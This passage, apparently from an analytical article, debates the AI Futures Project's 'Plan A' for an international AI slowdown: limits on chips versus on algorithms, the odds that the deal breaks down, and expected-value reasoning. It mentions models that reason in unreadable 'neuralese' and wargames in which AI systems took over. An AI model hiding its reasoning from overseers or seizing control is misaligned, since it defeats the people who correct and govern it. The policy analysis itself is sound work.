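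The main drawback, as Davidson acknowledges, is that progress through computing power is probably safer. Many current models reason in words that people can read. Developers under pressure to get more from each chip might switch to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that nobody can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He would reduce leaks by improving security and favoring algorithms that are useful only on very large numbers of chips.

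Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be very happy with it, but he preferred his own version for several reasons. He argued that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new methods are more likely than larger models of a familiar kind to defeat existing safety techniques. More chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. If a safe method needed ten times the computing power, a growing supply could provide it in a year or two, but with a fixed supply the work would go ten times slower.

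Limiting hardware would also help a reserve keep its value. Suppose a state hid 1 percent of the world's computing power in 2030 and added nothing. By 2040, its share would fall to 0.0001 percent under Plan A's growth but stay at about 1 percent under a freeze. Davidson's alternative would therefore make a sudden collapse less dangerous, but hidden and stored chips would matter much more while the deal lasted.

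Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post wanted to go further and destroy many existing chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment. The commenter thought a state would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train an advanced model. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more of a threat if few others had any. The commenter answered that most of those chips would probably fail within about five years, and that the United States and China would bomb such a project if they found it. An informal comment is weak support for the five-year figure, but a hidden fleet would certainly shrink without replacements.

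### The chance of a breakdown

One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying in its first ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that is just under 7 percent a year, or 19 percent in the first three years. This judgment includes forms of decay in which nobody would destroy anything. Another author, who considers breakdown the larger risk, puts the chance that a secret project would overtake the lawful projects, or be on course to do so, at about 20 percent.

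Kokotajlo considers a breakdown of the agreement the second most worrying way Plan A could fail, after regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake. He suggests that the parties might disagree about what was safe, or stop sharing information because of a war over Taiwan. His group has run about ten exercises in which players began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, he recalls, the players restricted computing power but required no transparency, and made little progress on safety. A new administration then removed the limits, and the AI systems took over. The exercises can't show how likely such a failure is, but they show that a pause can use up time without making the next race safer.

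Astral Codex Ten argues that the parties should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two, because the START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal both eventually failed.

Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down, the world would be no worse off than if there had never been one, partly because people would understand AI better by then. One of his co-authors is less sure, and warns that a collapse could easily be more dangerous than never slowing down if the parties had not prepared to destroy the new chips. Davidson thinks the answer depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. A faster race could hardly be worse if the original one was 99 percent likely to end in extinction, but if the risk was only 10 percent because a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could raise it greatly.

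Whether Plan A is worth attempting depends on how likely it is to fail and how dangerous an immediate race would be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the deal succeeds or ends with both sides destroying their new data centers. If the deal fails and the data centers survive, a faster race follows. An optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent for an immediate race and 50 percent for the faster one. The deal is then worth making only if the chance of the faster race is below 11 percent. For a pessimist who puts the two risks at 70 and 90 percent, the limit is 76 percent. If half of all deals break down, and in half of those neither side destroys anything, the chance of the faster race is 25 percent, so the optimist should reject Plan A and the pessimist should accept it. Kokotajlo, who thinks an immediate race would more likely than not end with AI out of control,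 is much closer to the pessimist.
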